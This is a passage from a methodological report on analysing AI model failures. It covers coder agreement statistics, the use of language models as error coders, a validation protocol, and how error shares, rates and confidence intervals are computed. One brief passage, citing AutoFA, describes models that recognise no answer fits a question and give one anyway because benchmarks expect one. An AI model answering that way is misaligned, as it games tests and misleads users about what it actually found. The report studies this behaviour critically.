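The rise from 0.69 to 0.76 may not mean that the coders had improved, because the figure also depends on which coders took part. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, provide the evidence to see this. They gave two AI agents a puzzle to solve together, with each agent seeing only part of the information. Four experts then read 100 of the conversations, half of them successful, and answered four yes-or-no questions about each:

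| Question | Fleiss' kappa, four experts | Range of Cohen's kappa over the six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Did every claim come from information the agents had? | 0.398 | 0.306–0.494 |
| Did either agent ask the other for a specific fact? | 0.650 | 0.467–0.772 |
| Did they combine both views before deciding? | 0.694 | 0.608–0.832 |
| Did the agent receiving an answer recompute it? | 0.567 | 0.368–0.696 |

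If only two of these experts had labeled the same cases with the same instructions, their agreement on the third question could have been anywhere from 0.61 to 0.83, depending on which two were chosen.

Sun and colleagues attribute the low agreement on the first question to how hard it is to find every invented detail in a long transcript. In one conversation about a street map, an agent listed walls in places where none existed because it had swapped the rows and columns of its own map. A coder would notice this only by checking the coordinates one at a time. The question also allows only a yes or no answer, so a single invented value among dozens of correct ones is enough for a "no". The paper describes agreement on all four questions as moderate to substantial, but the first question's score of 0.398 counts as moderate only if it is rounded up to 0.40.

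*Reading, Not Thinking* reports kappas of 0.57 to 0.69 for agreement between two language models and between each model and a joint set of labels produced by two people. None of these figures measures agreement between the two people. Raw agreement was between 75.0% and 81.8%, and all three sets of labels matched on 68.2% of cases. The paper reports a sample of 50 errors, but none of these percentages is possible with 50 cases, and all of them fit 44. If the missing six were errors on which the two people could not agree, leaving them out would have raised the figures. With 44 cases, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.57 is wide, from about 0.35 to 0.79.

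Cemri and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 for MAST, their taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems. This is the highest of these figures, but that doesn't mean MAST is the best taxonomy or has the clearest definitions.

| Study | Coders compared | Labels available | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues, last revision round | Four researchers | 40 error types, several per query | Fleiss 0.69, alpha 0.67 |
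| Ning and colleagues, full set | Two of the researchers | The same | Fleiss 0.76, alpha 0.78 |
| *Reading, Not Thinking* | Two people's joint labels and two models | Seven categories and a miscellaneous one | Cohen 0.57–0.69 |
| Sun and colleagues | Four experts | Four yes-or-no questions | Fleiss 0.40–0.69 |
| Cemri and colleagues | Experts who developed the taxonomy | 14 failure modes | Cohen 0.88 |

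Kappa depends on the number of labels, even when the coders' accuracy stays the same. If two coders each find the right label 85% of the time and otherwise pick a wrong one at random, and all the error types are equally common, their kappa is 0.49 with two types, 0.60 with three and 0.69 with ten. How common each type is matters even more. If there are two types and one makes up 95% of failures, the same coders would have a kappa of only 0.15.

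A longer list of labels also makes the coders' task harder, which tends to lower agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two annotators rated 25 responses from a language model on a five-level scale. They agreed on 68%, with a kappa of 0.54 (though one passage in the paper gives the kappa as 0.45). Merging the levels into "corrected" and "not corrected" raised agreement to 84% and kappa to 0.68, since disagreements within each group no longer counted.

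Agreement also depends on the coders' training. The experts who developed MAST had discussed its categories over several rounds, so their agreement shows what people with that experience can achieve. A newcomer who has only the written definitions might do worse. Seeing earlier labels can also raise agreement, because two people who check the same suggested label may both accept it even if they would have chosen different labels on their own. It is therefore unfair to compare a study whose coders saw earlier labels with one whose coders did not. The experts in *The Collaboration Tax* avoided this problem by working without seeing the automatic labels, the names of the models or the scores.

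### What to do with disagreements

An analyst can use coders' disagreements to find which definitions to improve. In the first example, the coders mostly disagreed about whether an error was perception or reasoning. If they read those 14 cases together, they might find that in many of them the model miscounted objects on the screen. One coder calls this perception because the model got the number wrong, and the other calls it reasoning because the model described each object correctly and then counted them wrong. They could add a rule to the codebook that an error is "perception" if the model misdescribes or omits an object, and "reasoning" if it lists them all correctly but adds them up wrong.

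Merging the two types would more easily raise raw agreement, from 80% to 94%, and kappa, from 0.66 to 0.73. But the labels would no longer show whether models need better vision or better reasoning, so a higher kappa after merging doesn't by itself mean the taxonomy is better.

Low agreement can also mean that a judgment is partly subjective. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) found that its annotators agreed most about whether an answer was complete and least about whether it kept to the scope of the question. The study also repeated five questions to check whether each annotator gave the same ratings twice. Repeating a few cases takes little extra work and helps explain why coders disagree. Coders who contradict themselves may be tired or may lack a clear rule. If each coder is consistent but they disagree with each other, they probably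 understand the definitions differently.

The team then adjudicates, choosing a final label for each disputed case so that there is a single set of labels to count. Coders may discuss the case until they agree, ask a third person to decide, or take a majority vote. Discussion uncovers the reasons for a disagreement, but a senior colleague may prevail without having the better argument. A majority vote avoids this and reduces the effect of differences in how strict coders are, though four coders can split evenly. The team should keep the original labels and record why it chose each final one. If the evidence supports two labels equally well, it is better to mark the case as undecided than to argue until someone gives in.

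Agreement figures should come from the labels that coders assigned before this discussion. Agreement reached by settling differences doesn't show how well the codebook works. *Move Fast and Mend Things* and *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* both report figures from before the discussion. In the second paper, the annotators independently counted 13 and 11 corrected responses out of 25, and the final count was 11. The difference between the two original counts shows roughly how much the result depends on the annotator.

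If adjudication leads to a change in the codebook, the coders need to test the revised version on fresh cases. They would probably agree more on the old cases because they remember the discussion, and a rule written to settle particular disputes may not help with others. Ning and colleagues coded 40 new queries in each round, so their agreement figures avoid this problem.

### Agreement on a wrong cause

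Agreement between coders measures whether the labels are consistent (reliability), but not whether they describe what actually went wrong (validity). Coders who share a mistaken rule will apply it consistently and get a high kappa.

*Reading, Not Thinking* has a rule of this kind, under which coders apply the calculation label to any error involving numbers, formulas or mathematical reasoning. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered the question about the hiker's speed with "12" and no working, every coder following this rule would have labelled it a calculation error, although the model may not have calculated anything. The paper reports that calculation errors dominate on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, and links this to models skipping their step-by-step work. But almost every wrong answer on GSM8K involves a number, so the rule would produce much the same result whatever caused the errors.

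The people and the language models in that study also received the same hint, that two categories cover about 90% of errors. A shared hint can increase agreement while making the labels less accurate, and so can a shared reference answer. For example, coders who trusted the faulty reference query for the question about membership levels would all have agreed that DIN-SQL's query was wrong.

An analyst can test validity by creating failures with a known cause. For example, the analyst could blur part of a screenshot that a model normally reads correctly, collect the attempts that now fail, and mix them with ordinary failures. Coders who don't know which are which should label most of the blurred-screenshot failures as perception errors. If they agree on "reasoning" instead, the definitions are reliable but not valid. This test covers only the causes that an analyst knows how to create, and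 the created failures may be easier to diagnose than natural ones.

Low reliability limits validity, because two coders who give the same failure different primary labels can't both be right. But the labels with the highest agreement aren't always the most useful. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the experts agreed least on the question about invented claims, yet that question best separated failed conversations from successful ones. Dropping it to raise the average kappa would have removed one of the study's main findings.

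### The objection from interpretive research

Some qualitative researchers object to agreement statistics altogether. They see a code as an interpretation that depends on what the analyst knows and notices, so a second analyst who reads the same material differently has not made an error. For example, Glaser coded the nurse's remark "He was so young" as an estimate of social loss, but another analyst might have coded it as the nurse's own grief. Researchers could learn something from both readings, and training the analysts until they choose the same code would discard one of those readings.

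These researchers also worry that setting a target kappa changes what people code. Analysts can easily agree on whether a remark mentions a patient's age, but may disagree about what the age meant to the nurse, which is the more interesting question. A high kappa can then make a shallow analysis look objective.

Supporters of agreement checks reply that an interpretation should be clear enough for someone else to recognize in the data. Comparing labels exposes vague definitions and private assumptions, and it helps teams that split up the material. Both sides have a point, but about different stages of an error analysis. During open coding, a disagreement may reveal a kind of failure that one reader missed, and there is little reason to quantify it. Once the codebook is fixed and the coders start counting, a disagreement changes the results.

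A statement such as "55% of failures are perception errors" implies that another competent coder using the same definitions would find about the same percentage. If a second coder finds 35% and labels most of the difference as reasoning errors, a developer could fix a different problem depending on whose labels the study published. Error studies that report percentages therefore need to check that coders agree, whereas Glaser's account of social loss did not need this check because it contained no percentages.

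## Using language models as coders

In Ning and colleagues' study, two people labelled 2,490 failed SQL queries by hand, but SQL queries are short. Few current studies could do the same, because one agent's trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) and a benchmark run on dozens of models produces thousands of failures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used roughly 7,200 calls to a language model to process about 7,000 failures in about three hours. At five minutes per failure, a person would have needed almost 600 hours.

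When a language model assigns the labels, they can be wrong for the same reasons as the outputs they describe. How much this matters depends on which parts of the coding people still do themselves.

### Who does what

The most cautious approach is to have a person check each item of the model's work, as with the codebook changes in *Reading, Not Thinking* and the labels in *TuringSpace*. Relabelling every case loses the time saved by using a model, since someone still has to read all the failures.

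Other researchers leave the reading to a model but decide on the categories themselves. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) had a model describe more than 30,000 faulty reasoning steps in its own words. A program grouped similar descriptions, and the researchers merged the groups into eight categories. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) wrote the codebook first. A model then applied it to about 3,000 emails, and people checked samples of the results.

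In ErrorMap, a procedure by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, a language model labels the failures, creates the categories and sorts the failures into them. People choose the data and settings beforehand and evaluate the taxonomy afterwards.

### ErrorMap step by step

1. Select the failures. Where a benchmark gives partial marks, ErrorMap counts anything below about 70% of the maximum as a failure. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues set this bar high on purpose, because the model can later leave a case blank if it finds no error, but it never sees a failure that the selection left out. For ErrorAtlas they took about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset. Every model and dataset contributed the same fraction, so the pooled percentages need no reweighting.

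2. Diagnose each failure. A language model acting as a judge (gpt-oss-120b in these experiments) receives the question, the failed answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers by other models. The correct answers help because a reference often gives only the final result, without the working. The judge lists what a correct answer requires. For each requirement, it records whether the failed answer meets it and quotes the evidence. It then writes a short summary of the first major error and a free-form label.

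3. Build the categories. A model reads a batch of labels, with the number of times each occurs, and proposes categories with descriptions. It revises them as it reads further batches, then checks the finished list for overlaps. Its instructions limit the number of categories and ask it to name skills instead of subjects, such as "Factual Error" and not "Incorrect Anatomical Knowledge".

4. Assign the failures. The model puts each label in the single category that fits best, or in "Other".

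5. Divide the categories. The procedure repeats steps 3 and 4 within each category to produce subcategories. One branch runs from computation errors to misapplied formulas to errors in spatial geometry.

In one published example, the task is to find all positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*³ + *b*³ + *c*³ = 2001. The solutions are the three orderings of 10, 10 and 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite found all three but gave only one as its final answer. The judge broke a correct solution into six requirements, identified that the model had also skipped the case where the largest number is 9, and chose the label "Incomplete solution set".

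An analyst using the ready-made ErrorAtlas categories can skip the steps that build new ones. Either way, ErrorMap sorts each error by its label alone. A human coder using constant comparison returns to the output when a code doesn't quite fit a category. ErrorMap doesn't reread the output, so a misleading label from step 2 carries through to the final counts.

### The evidence for ErrorMap

Most of the accuracy checks used another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as a second judge. Given the first judge's full analysis of a failure, it accepted the analysis in 91% of cases. In a separate test, it was given the category ErrorMap had assigned and another category drawn at random, and it chose the assigned one 92% of the time.

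The second test is easy to pass. Suppose ErrorMap labels a failure "logical reasoning error" when "incomplete reasoning" would be right. If the random alternative is "unit conversion error", the second judge will choose "logical reasoning error", and the test will count a wrong label as accurate. ErrorAtlas has 17 categories, so the random alternative would be the right one only once in 16 times. The first test has a different weakness, because a judge that reads a fluent explanation before assessing the answer independently may accept the explanation.

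Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeated the diagnosis with a reworded prompt and read 100 pairs of old and new labels. In 45 pairs the labels shared a concept, with one covering only part of the other. In 30 they differed only in how specific they were, and in the remaining 25 they named different errors. Some failures contain several errors, so both labels may be defensible, but rewording the prompt will still change a count that allows one label per failure.

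The list of categories was more stable. When the researchers reworded the prompt and enlarged the sample from 10% to 15% of failures, they recovered 88% of the original categories. With a smaller model and a 5% sample, they recovered only 52%, though these included eight of the ten most common. They also compared ErrorMap's results on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with the benchmark creators' manual breakdown of GPT-4o's errors. The proportions were similar, though this doesn't show that the two analyses agreed on individual cases.

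None of these checks compares ErrorMap's label for each failure with a label that a person assigned independently. They are therefore stronger evidence that ErrorMap finds sensible categories than that it counts the failures in each category correctly.

### Steadier categories than counts

Pham and colleagues tested these two claims separately. In GRACE, models answer questions from a supplied text, and each step of their written reasoning is judged by whether the text supports it. The model Qwen3.5-27B wrote the first set of critiques. The researchers turned each critique into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used a clustering program to group critiques with similar embeddings.

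The clustering program found 138 groups, but one of them, "Formal Logical Fallacy", contained about 10,700 steps. The model had described most faulty deductions in the same general terms, so the program could not separate them. The researchers then changed the prompt to ask for the form of the premises and the operation attempted in each step. With the new descriptions, the program split the deductive errors into 53 groups, which people merged into four categories.

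To see how much depended on Qwen, they had Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, critique the same steps, and assigned each critique to the nearest existing group. The shares of the four deductive categories were:

| Category | What the step does | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule violation | Breaks a condition stated in the text | 27.4% | 26.2% |
| Reversed reasoning | Turns a logical or causal relation around | 25.7% | 13.3% |
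| Overreaching claim | Concludes more than the premises support | 23.8% | 28.4% |
| Wrong argument reading | Mistakes what the argument claims | 21.7% | 25.7% |

The share of errors coded as reversed reasoning fell by almost half, even though the reasoning under study had not changed. In Pham and colleagues' figures, reversed reasoning dropped from second place to last and overreaching claims rose from third to first, although they write that the ranking stayed the same. The shares of the four categories for errors about facts in the text each moved by no more than three points.

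The definitions allow such a shift. The argument "All members pay a fee, and Ana pays a fee, so Ana is a member" reverses the first statement and also concludes more than the premises support. One coder could reasonably choose "reversed reasoning" and another "overreaching claim", and each could do so consistently thousands of times.

Assigning every critique to the nearest existing group can't reveal a missing category, so the researchers also repeated the whole discovery process with Gemma. After people merged Gemma's groups, the result was the same eight categories, with reversed reasoning at 16.7%. The merging probably contributed to this match, since people who knew the first taxonomy could have sorted the new groups to fit it. Gemma's largest group under "wrong argument reading" was called "False Negative Context Claim", although in the original run, groups with almost the same name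 had gone under "evidence neglect", the category for steps that overlook information in the text.

GRACE also shows how well models apply a finished taxonomy. People labelled 2,044 steps, chosen because three model judges had disagreed about them. Agreement between the people was good, with a kappa of 0.82 on whether a step was faulty and 0.75 on the type of error. The models' scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

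F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81 out of 100 at detecting faulty steps and 72 at naming the type of error. GPT-5.4 scored 79 and 58. The cases were deliberately hard, so the scores would be higher on an ordinary sample. The gap between the two tasks still matters for error analysis, because a model can be reliable at detecting errors but much less reliable at classifying them.

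### Adding a critic

A second reading can remove some wrong labels. Dunivin and colleagues studied emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed whether new projects were succeeding. Coding these emails poses the same problem as coding model outputs. GPT-4o applied six codes, such as "mentor engagement", using a separate prompt for each and giving a reason for every label.

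The model did well on a test set, with F1 scores between 0.74 and 1.00. For each code, the researchers then checked 60 emails that the model had given that code in the full collection. Between 8% and 53% of these labels were wrong, depending on the code, and the error rate was highest for mentor engagement.

Rare codes can produce such a drop even when the model's error rates stay the same. The test set contained unusually many emails that fitted the codes, whereas mentor engagement occurred in only about 4% of a random sample. Suppose a model finds 90% of true cases of an error type and wrongly flags 5% of the other failures. If half of 1,000 failures contain the error, the model flags 450 correctly and 25 wrongly, so its precision is 95%. If only 40 contain it, the model flags 36 correctly and 48 wrongly, so its precision is 43%, and an analyst who counts the labels will report 84 cases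 instead of 40. The researchers also tightened their definitions after seeing the mistakes, so base rates only partly explain the email results.

Most of the wrong labels came from misreading a code's definition. Others came from confusing discussion of a criterion with its use. For example, when members debated whether a rule existed, the model took this as a judgment that a project had followed the rule. A coder of reasoning traces could make a similar mistake by recording "wrong formula" when the model under study had considered a wrong formula but rejected it.

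Dunivin and colleagues wrote these two faults into a prompt for a critic, which was another call to the same GPT-4o. The critic reread each email that had received one of the four troublesome codes, along with the definition and the first call's reason. It was to remove the label only if no valid reason for it remained. On a random sample, with estimates adjusted for the rare codes, F1 changed as follows:

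| Code | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Technical and market | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Cultural alignment | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Policy compliance | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The critic helped because people had first read the mistakes and told it what to look for. For policy compliance, every label it rejected was wrong, but it caught only 58% of the wrong labels. For mentor engagement, it caught 84% of the wrong labels, but about a fifth of the labels it rejected were correct.

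Checking only the positive labels kept the cost down, since the first pass applied each code to about 15% of emails on average. But a critic that checks only positive labels can't recover cases the first pass missed. Dunivin and colleagues therefore recommend applying codes generously in the first pass, leaving the critic to remove the excess, and sampling the unlabelled cases when a code is common.

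### Searching for narrower mechanisms

A label such as "reasoning error" may be correct but too broad to help a developer much. Two tools released in 2026 look for more specific patterns.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scale AI system that proposes patterns and measures them in separate steps. Agents called Scouts each read a small sample of traces and propose hypotheses. Agents called Investigators then test one hypothesis each, using a language model to extract the relevant feature from every trace and comparing how often it occurs in different groups, such as failed and successful runs. The final report includes only the hypotheses that an Investigator marked as confirmed, each with a frequency and a list of supporting traces.

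Some patterns are visible only across many runs. *Insights Generator*, a company announcement by Manglik, Chatrath and Xue (2026), describes 17 failed attempts at spreadsheet tasks in which the agent switched on the same Excel setting to fix a problem. The setting had no effect in that environment, but switching it on would have looked reasonable in a single trace.

Testing a hypothesis on every trace doesn't guarantee a useful finding. In one example from the paper, models used Python in 112 failed runs on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. In 94 of these runs, the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. This nearly restates the failure, since code that runs normally but gives a wrong answer often contains the wrong mathematics. The paper also reports that none of 19 runs that cross-checked their results detected the mistake. If all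 19 came from failed runs, that is also unsurprising, because a run that caught its mistake could have gone on to succeed and would then not be among the failures.

Model judges clearly preferred Insights Generator's reports, but human experts rated its findings about the same as the runner-up's. When Claude Opus 4.6 compared reports from competing systems on two benchmarks, Insights Generator won 76.0% of its comparisons and the runner-up won 60.7%. GPT-5.4 ranked the systems in nearly the same order. Twelve experts then rated individual findings from the top two systems, which averaged 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, with the runner-up slightly ahead on correctness. The experts barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10), so their ratings can't settle which system is better. The judges' and experts' results also differ partly because the judges compared whole reports, while the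 experts rated individual findings.

The system's advantage was clearer in a practical test. Manglik and colleagues gave each of twelve engineers one of the two reports and asked them to improve a spreadsheet agent that passed 27.0% of tasks. The average pass rate rose to 57.4% with the Insights Generator report and 43.2% with the other. But all six engineers in each group read the same report, so the trial compared two particular reports more than the systems that produced them.

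These analyses are cheap compared with an expert's time. A report on the spreadsheet and exam benchmarks cost $44 on average and took 48 minutes. A report on APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional tasks with much longer traces, cost about $174, or $19 with the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash.

NVIDIA's AutoFA, released in November 2026, starts from a fixed taxonomy and adds finer categories to it. A coding agent reads traces, proposes recurring failure mechanisms and writes a Python program to detect each one. On the visual benchmark BabyVision, the fixed taxonomy put 89% of failures in one category, "observation failure", and AutoFA added 13 categories. These figures are provisional because this report's only source for them is Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written summary of NVIDIA's post.

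One mechanism was an inability to abstain. When asked which line on a chart stays above the others, a model worked out that none does. It then reasoned that benchmark questions usually expect a line, and named one. Barlark attributes 26% of BabyVision failures to this mechanism. If the 26% and the 89% are shares of the same set of failures, at least 15% of the failures belong to both groups, and in some of those the model may have seen the picture correctly. Under the finer categories, 11% of failures on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, were also attributed to wrong reference answers.

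A detector written as a program applies the same rule every time, and anyone can read that rule, but it can still match the wrong cases. According to Barlark, reviewers found that AutoFA's claims fitted the behaviour in 78% to 90% of the cases they checked, compared with 60% to 69% for a baseline method. When NVIDIA pooled four benchmarks, the two methods tied at 75%.

### What can go wrong

A model coder can give a convincing explanation that is contradicted by the output it is coding. One question in ErrorMap's published examples presents a speech in which Stalin lists Russia's past defeats, and asks which later Soviet foreign-policy decision the speech best supports. The reference answer is the creation of the Warsaw Pact, but DeepSeek-V3 chose the launch of Sputnik. To support its diagnosis, the model coder wrote that DeepSeek-V3 "never mentions the Warsaw Pact", but DeepSeek-V3 had discussed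 the pact by name and rejected it. The label, a misinterpretation of historical context, could still be right even though part of the evidence given for it was false.

Another example is a geometry problem about the regions that nine planes create. The judge reported that a model had wrongly assumed the planes were in general position, meaning that no two are parallel and no more than three meet at a point, and so got 166 instead of 48. But nine planes in general position create 130 regions:

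1 + 9 + 36 + 84 = 130

The assumption can't explain the answer by itself, so the model must also have miscalculated or used another formula.

ErrorMap's prompt makes such explanations more likely by instructing the judge to describe weaknesses in the model's thinking, and to replace a label such as "Wrong multiple choice selection" with one such as "Misinterpretation of concept". If a model reasons correctly and then picks the wrong letter, replacing the accurate first label with the second records a misunderstanding that didn't occur. Even a real error may not have caused the failure. In GRACE's human-labelled set, 49.5% of the traces with at least one faulty step still reached the right answer.

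The reference answer can also shape the diagnosis. When asked what the drug Tasmar contains, GPT-4o named the active ingredient and described the drug's use. The reference also listed every inactive ingredient, so the judge treated the full list as a requirement and recorded an omission. Some readers would agree, but someone asking that question might want only the active ingredient. Omissions are among the most common errors in ErrorAtlas, and some may reflect the detail in the references more than a weakness in the models.

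Even a careful coder can misclassify an error when the written reasoning didn't produce the answer. Suppose a model chooses option C because C was correct in every example in its prompt, then writes a paragraph of chemistry to justify it. A coder who finds a mistake in the chemistry will record a knowledge error, although correcting the chemistry might not change the answer. Pham and colleagues distinguish this lack of process faithfulness from what GRACE measures, which is whether the supplied text supports each step. Researchers can test for process faithfulness by changing the prompt or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

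A judge may also miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Reference answers reduce this risk, but they rarely cover every step. In GRACE, the model that wrote the first critiques was one of the ten whose reasoning it critiqued. For the final labels, Pham and colleagues used three judges, two of them Qwen models, and sent people only the traces on which the judges disagreed. This was an efficient way to build a hard test, but it couldn't reveal mistakes that all three judges shared. None of these studies measures how common shared mistakes are.

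Finally, small changes in the procedure can change the labels. When Gemma-4-31B classified the same steps in GRACE with the same definitions, but one step at a time instead of a whole trace at once, its score rose from 59 to 70 on errors about facts in the text and fell from 58 to 49 on deductive errors. An analyst who tuned the procedure on only one of these kinds of error would have made it worse for the other.

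### A validation protocol

An analyst can test for most of these problems before publishing any counts. The steps below draw on the studies above and on what those studies did not check.

1. Have two people independently label a random sample of failures before they see any of the model's labels or reasons, and settle their disagreements. Use other cases to develop the prompt, because a prompt tuned on the test sample will look better than it is. Keep the natural mix of errors, and draw a new sample if the benchmark or the models change.

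2. Calculate precision and recall for each error type, and report them beside the agreement between the two people. If a type occurs in 4% of failures, a sample of 300 will contain only about 12 cases. To estimate its precision, check an extra sample of the failures that the model gave that label. To look for missed cases, read a random sample of failures that did not get the label, and apply the same rule of thumb as for saturation if none turn up.

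3. Add some controls. Give the model a few correct outputs marked as failures, and see whether it leaves them blank or invents an error. Include failures with a known cause, such as the blurred screenshots described earlier. Use a program to confirm that every quotation offered as evidence appears in the output, and have a person check claims that something is missing.

4. Repeat the coding with a model from another family, which should start from the original outputs and not from the first model's labels. Have people read some of the cases on which the two models agree as well as those on which they differ.

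5. Run the first model again, once with the same prompt and once with a reworded one. Record how many individual labels change and how far each error share moves. If a type accounts for 26% of errors with one coder and 13% with another, publish both figures, and don't base a ranking on either until people have labelled enough cases to show which is closer.

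## Counting error types without being misled

Once coders have labelled the failures, the analyst counts each error type and turns the counts into percentages. Which of two models has the higher percentage for an error type can depend on what the analyst divides by.

### Error share and error rate

The error share describes a model's failures, and the error rate describes how the model copes with a particular situation:

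error share = failures that contain the error type ÷ all failures

error rate = cases in which the error type occurs ÷ cases in which it could occur

Ning and colleagues give both figures for each part of a SQL query. They calculate the error rate for `UNION` by dividing the number of queries with a `UNION` error by the number of questions whose reference query uses `UNION`. The published percentages imply that 16 of the 2,288 questions needed `UNION` and about 1,092 needed `WHERE`.

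| | SmBop | BRIDGE | GAZP | DIN-SQL with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 431 | 853 | 1,062 | 304 |
| Failures with a `UNION` error | 9 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| `UNION` error share | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| `UNION` error rate | 56.3% | 56.3% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Failures with a `WHERE` error | 206 | 299 | 328 | 129 |
| `WHERE` error share | 47.8% | 35.1% | 30.9% | 42.4% |
| `WHERE` error rate | 18.9% | 27.4% | 30.0% | 11.8% |

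Each system went wrong on at least half of the questions that needed `UNION`, but `UNION` errors make up less than 4% of every system's failures because the benchmark has few such questions. Even if DIN-SQL had failed all 16 of those questions, `UNION` errors would have appeared in only 5.3% of its failures. A developer who saw only the shares would probably ignore these errors, but the error rate matters more to a user who often needs to merge two lists.

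With `WHERE`, the share makes the better system look worse. `WHERE` errors account for 42.4% of DIN-SQL's failures and 30.9% of GAZP's, which might suggest that DIN-SQL is worse at setting conditions. In fact it made `WHERE` errors in 129 queries and GAZP made them in 328. DIN-SQL's share is higher because it made even fewer mistakes of other kinds. The two measures are linked:

error share = error rate × cases where the error could occur ÷ all failures

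For DIN-SQL this is 0.118 × 1,092 ÷ 304 ≈ 42.4%. The share therefore depends on the error itself, the benchmark's mix of questions, and the model's other mistakes.

The same thing can happen when a developer updates a single model. Suppose the old version fails 300 tasks, 60 of them with calculation errors, and the new version fails 100, 40 of them with calculation errors. Calculation errors have fallen by a third, but their share of failures has doubled from 20% to 40%. Calculation is now a more promising target for the next repair, although the model has become better at it.

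The denominator of an error rate should be the number of cases where the error could occur, which can be hard to define. For example, a system can leave out a `DISTINCT` that the question requires or add one that it doesn't. Ning and colleagues combine the two errors and divide by the number of queries that need `DISTINCT` (apparently 230), although an unnecessary `DISTINCT` is mostly a risk in the other 2,058. Separate rates are clearer. DIN-SQL left out a required `DISTINCT` in 12 of the 230 queries (5.2%) and added an unnecessary one 11 times, or in about 0.5% of the rest. The paper's combined rate for DIN-SQL, 1.74%, must be a mistake, because 23 errors in 230 queries is 10.0%.

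The comparison of `WHERE` errors still holds despite this problem. Removing every case of an unnecessary `WHERE` would lower DIN-SQL's error rate to no less than 10.6% and GAZP's to 27.6%. Both rates also leave out any errors in queries that happened to return the right result, because the coders read only failed queries.

Some errors could occur on any test question. Ning and colleagues give no error rates for misunderstandings such as confusing two tables, but every query uses a table, so the analyst can divide the number of table errors by all 2,288 questions. This gives a rate of 2.3% for DIN-SQL and 12.0% for GAZP.

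### Failures with several labels

A failed query can have several labels, so DIN-SQL's shares for the 13 query parts add up to 136%. On average, a failed query had errors in 1.36 parts. A pie chart of these shares would be wrong because its slices have to add up to 100%.

An analyst can't add the shares of two error types to find how many failures contain at least one of them. Among DIN-SQL's failures, 42% contain a `WHERE` error and 31% contain a `SELECT` error, so the proportion with at least one could be anywhere from 42% to 73%, depending on how often the two occur together. Finding the true figure requires going back to the labels and counting each query with either error once.

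Some studies report each error type as a share of all errors instead of a share of failures. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) annotated 841 errors in 148 traces of agents searching the web and fixing software, an average of 5.68 per trace. Badly formatted output and failures to follow instructions made up 353 of the errors, or 42%. The share of traces containing such an error could differ from 42%, because an agent can repeat one formatting mistake at every step, and each repetition counts as a separate error.

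*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate business software, records whether each of six error types occurred in a run, not how often. Agents chose the wrong operation in 10.3% of 3,955 runs. This is an error rate because an agent could make the mistake in any run, so comparing it with the 42% from TRAIL would be meaningless.

### How uncertain a count is

DIN-SQL's `UNION` error rate of 62.5% is exact for the 16 questions in the test, but it is weak evidence of how the system would do on other questions that need `UNION`. A 95% confidence interval measures this uncertainty. The usual formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works poorly for small samples and rare errors. If an error type occurs in 1 of 100 failures, the formula gives an interval from −1% to 3%, and if it occurs in none, the interval is 0% to 0%.

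Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated benchmark results for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

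Here *p* is the observed proportion, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For DIN-SQL's 10 errors in 16 questions:

(0.625 + 0.120 ± 0.266) ÷ 1.240 ≈ 0.39 to 0.82

| Observed | Proportion | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| DIN-SQL, `UNION` errors: 10 of 16 | 62.5% | 39% to 82% |
| GAZP, `UNION` errors: 8 of 16 | 50.0% | 28% to 72% |
| DIN-SQL, `WHERE` errors: 129 of 1,092 | 11.8% | 10% to 14% |
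| GAZP, `WHERE` errors: 328 of 1,092 | 30.0% | 27% to 33% |
| An error type found in 20 of 100 coded failures | 20.0% | 13% to 29% |
| An error type found in 1 of 100 coded failures | 1.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |

The intervals for `UNION` suggest only that these systems probably fail on a large proportion of such questions. They don't show which system is worst. GAZP made just two fewer errors than DIN-SQL, and because both systems answered the same 16 questions, the analyst should look at the ones that only one system got wrong. The evidence against DIN-SQL would be strongest if it made all eight of GAZP's errors and two more. Even then, if the systems were equally good, two such questions would both favor the same system half the time.

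Coding 100 failures, a common sample size, leaves a wide margin of error too. An error type found in 20 of them could plausibly make up from an eighth to more than a quarter of all failures, so its rank may be due to chance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no data with fewer than 100 cases. In its simulations, intervals from bootstrapping, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data, were almost always too narrow for samples this small.

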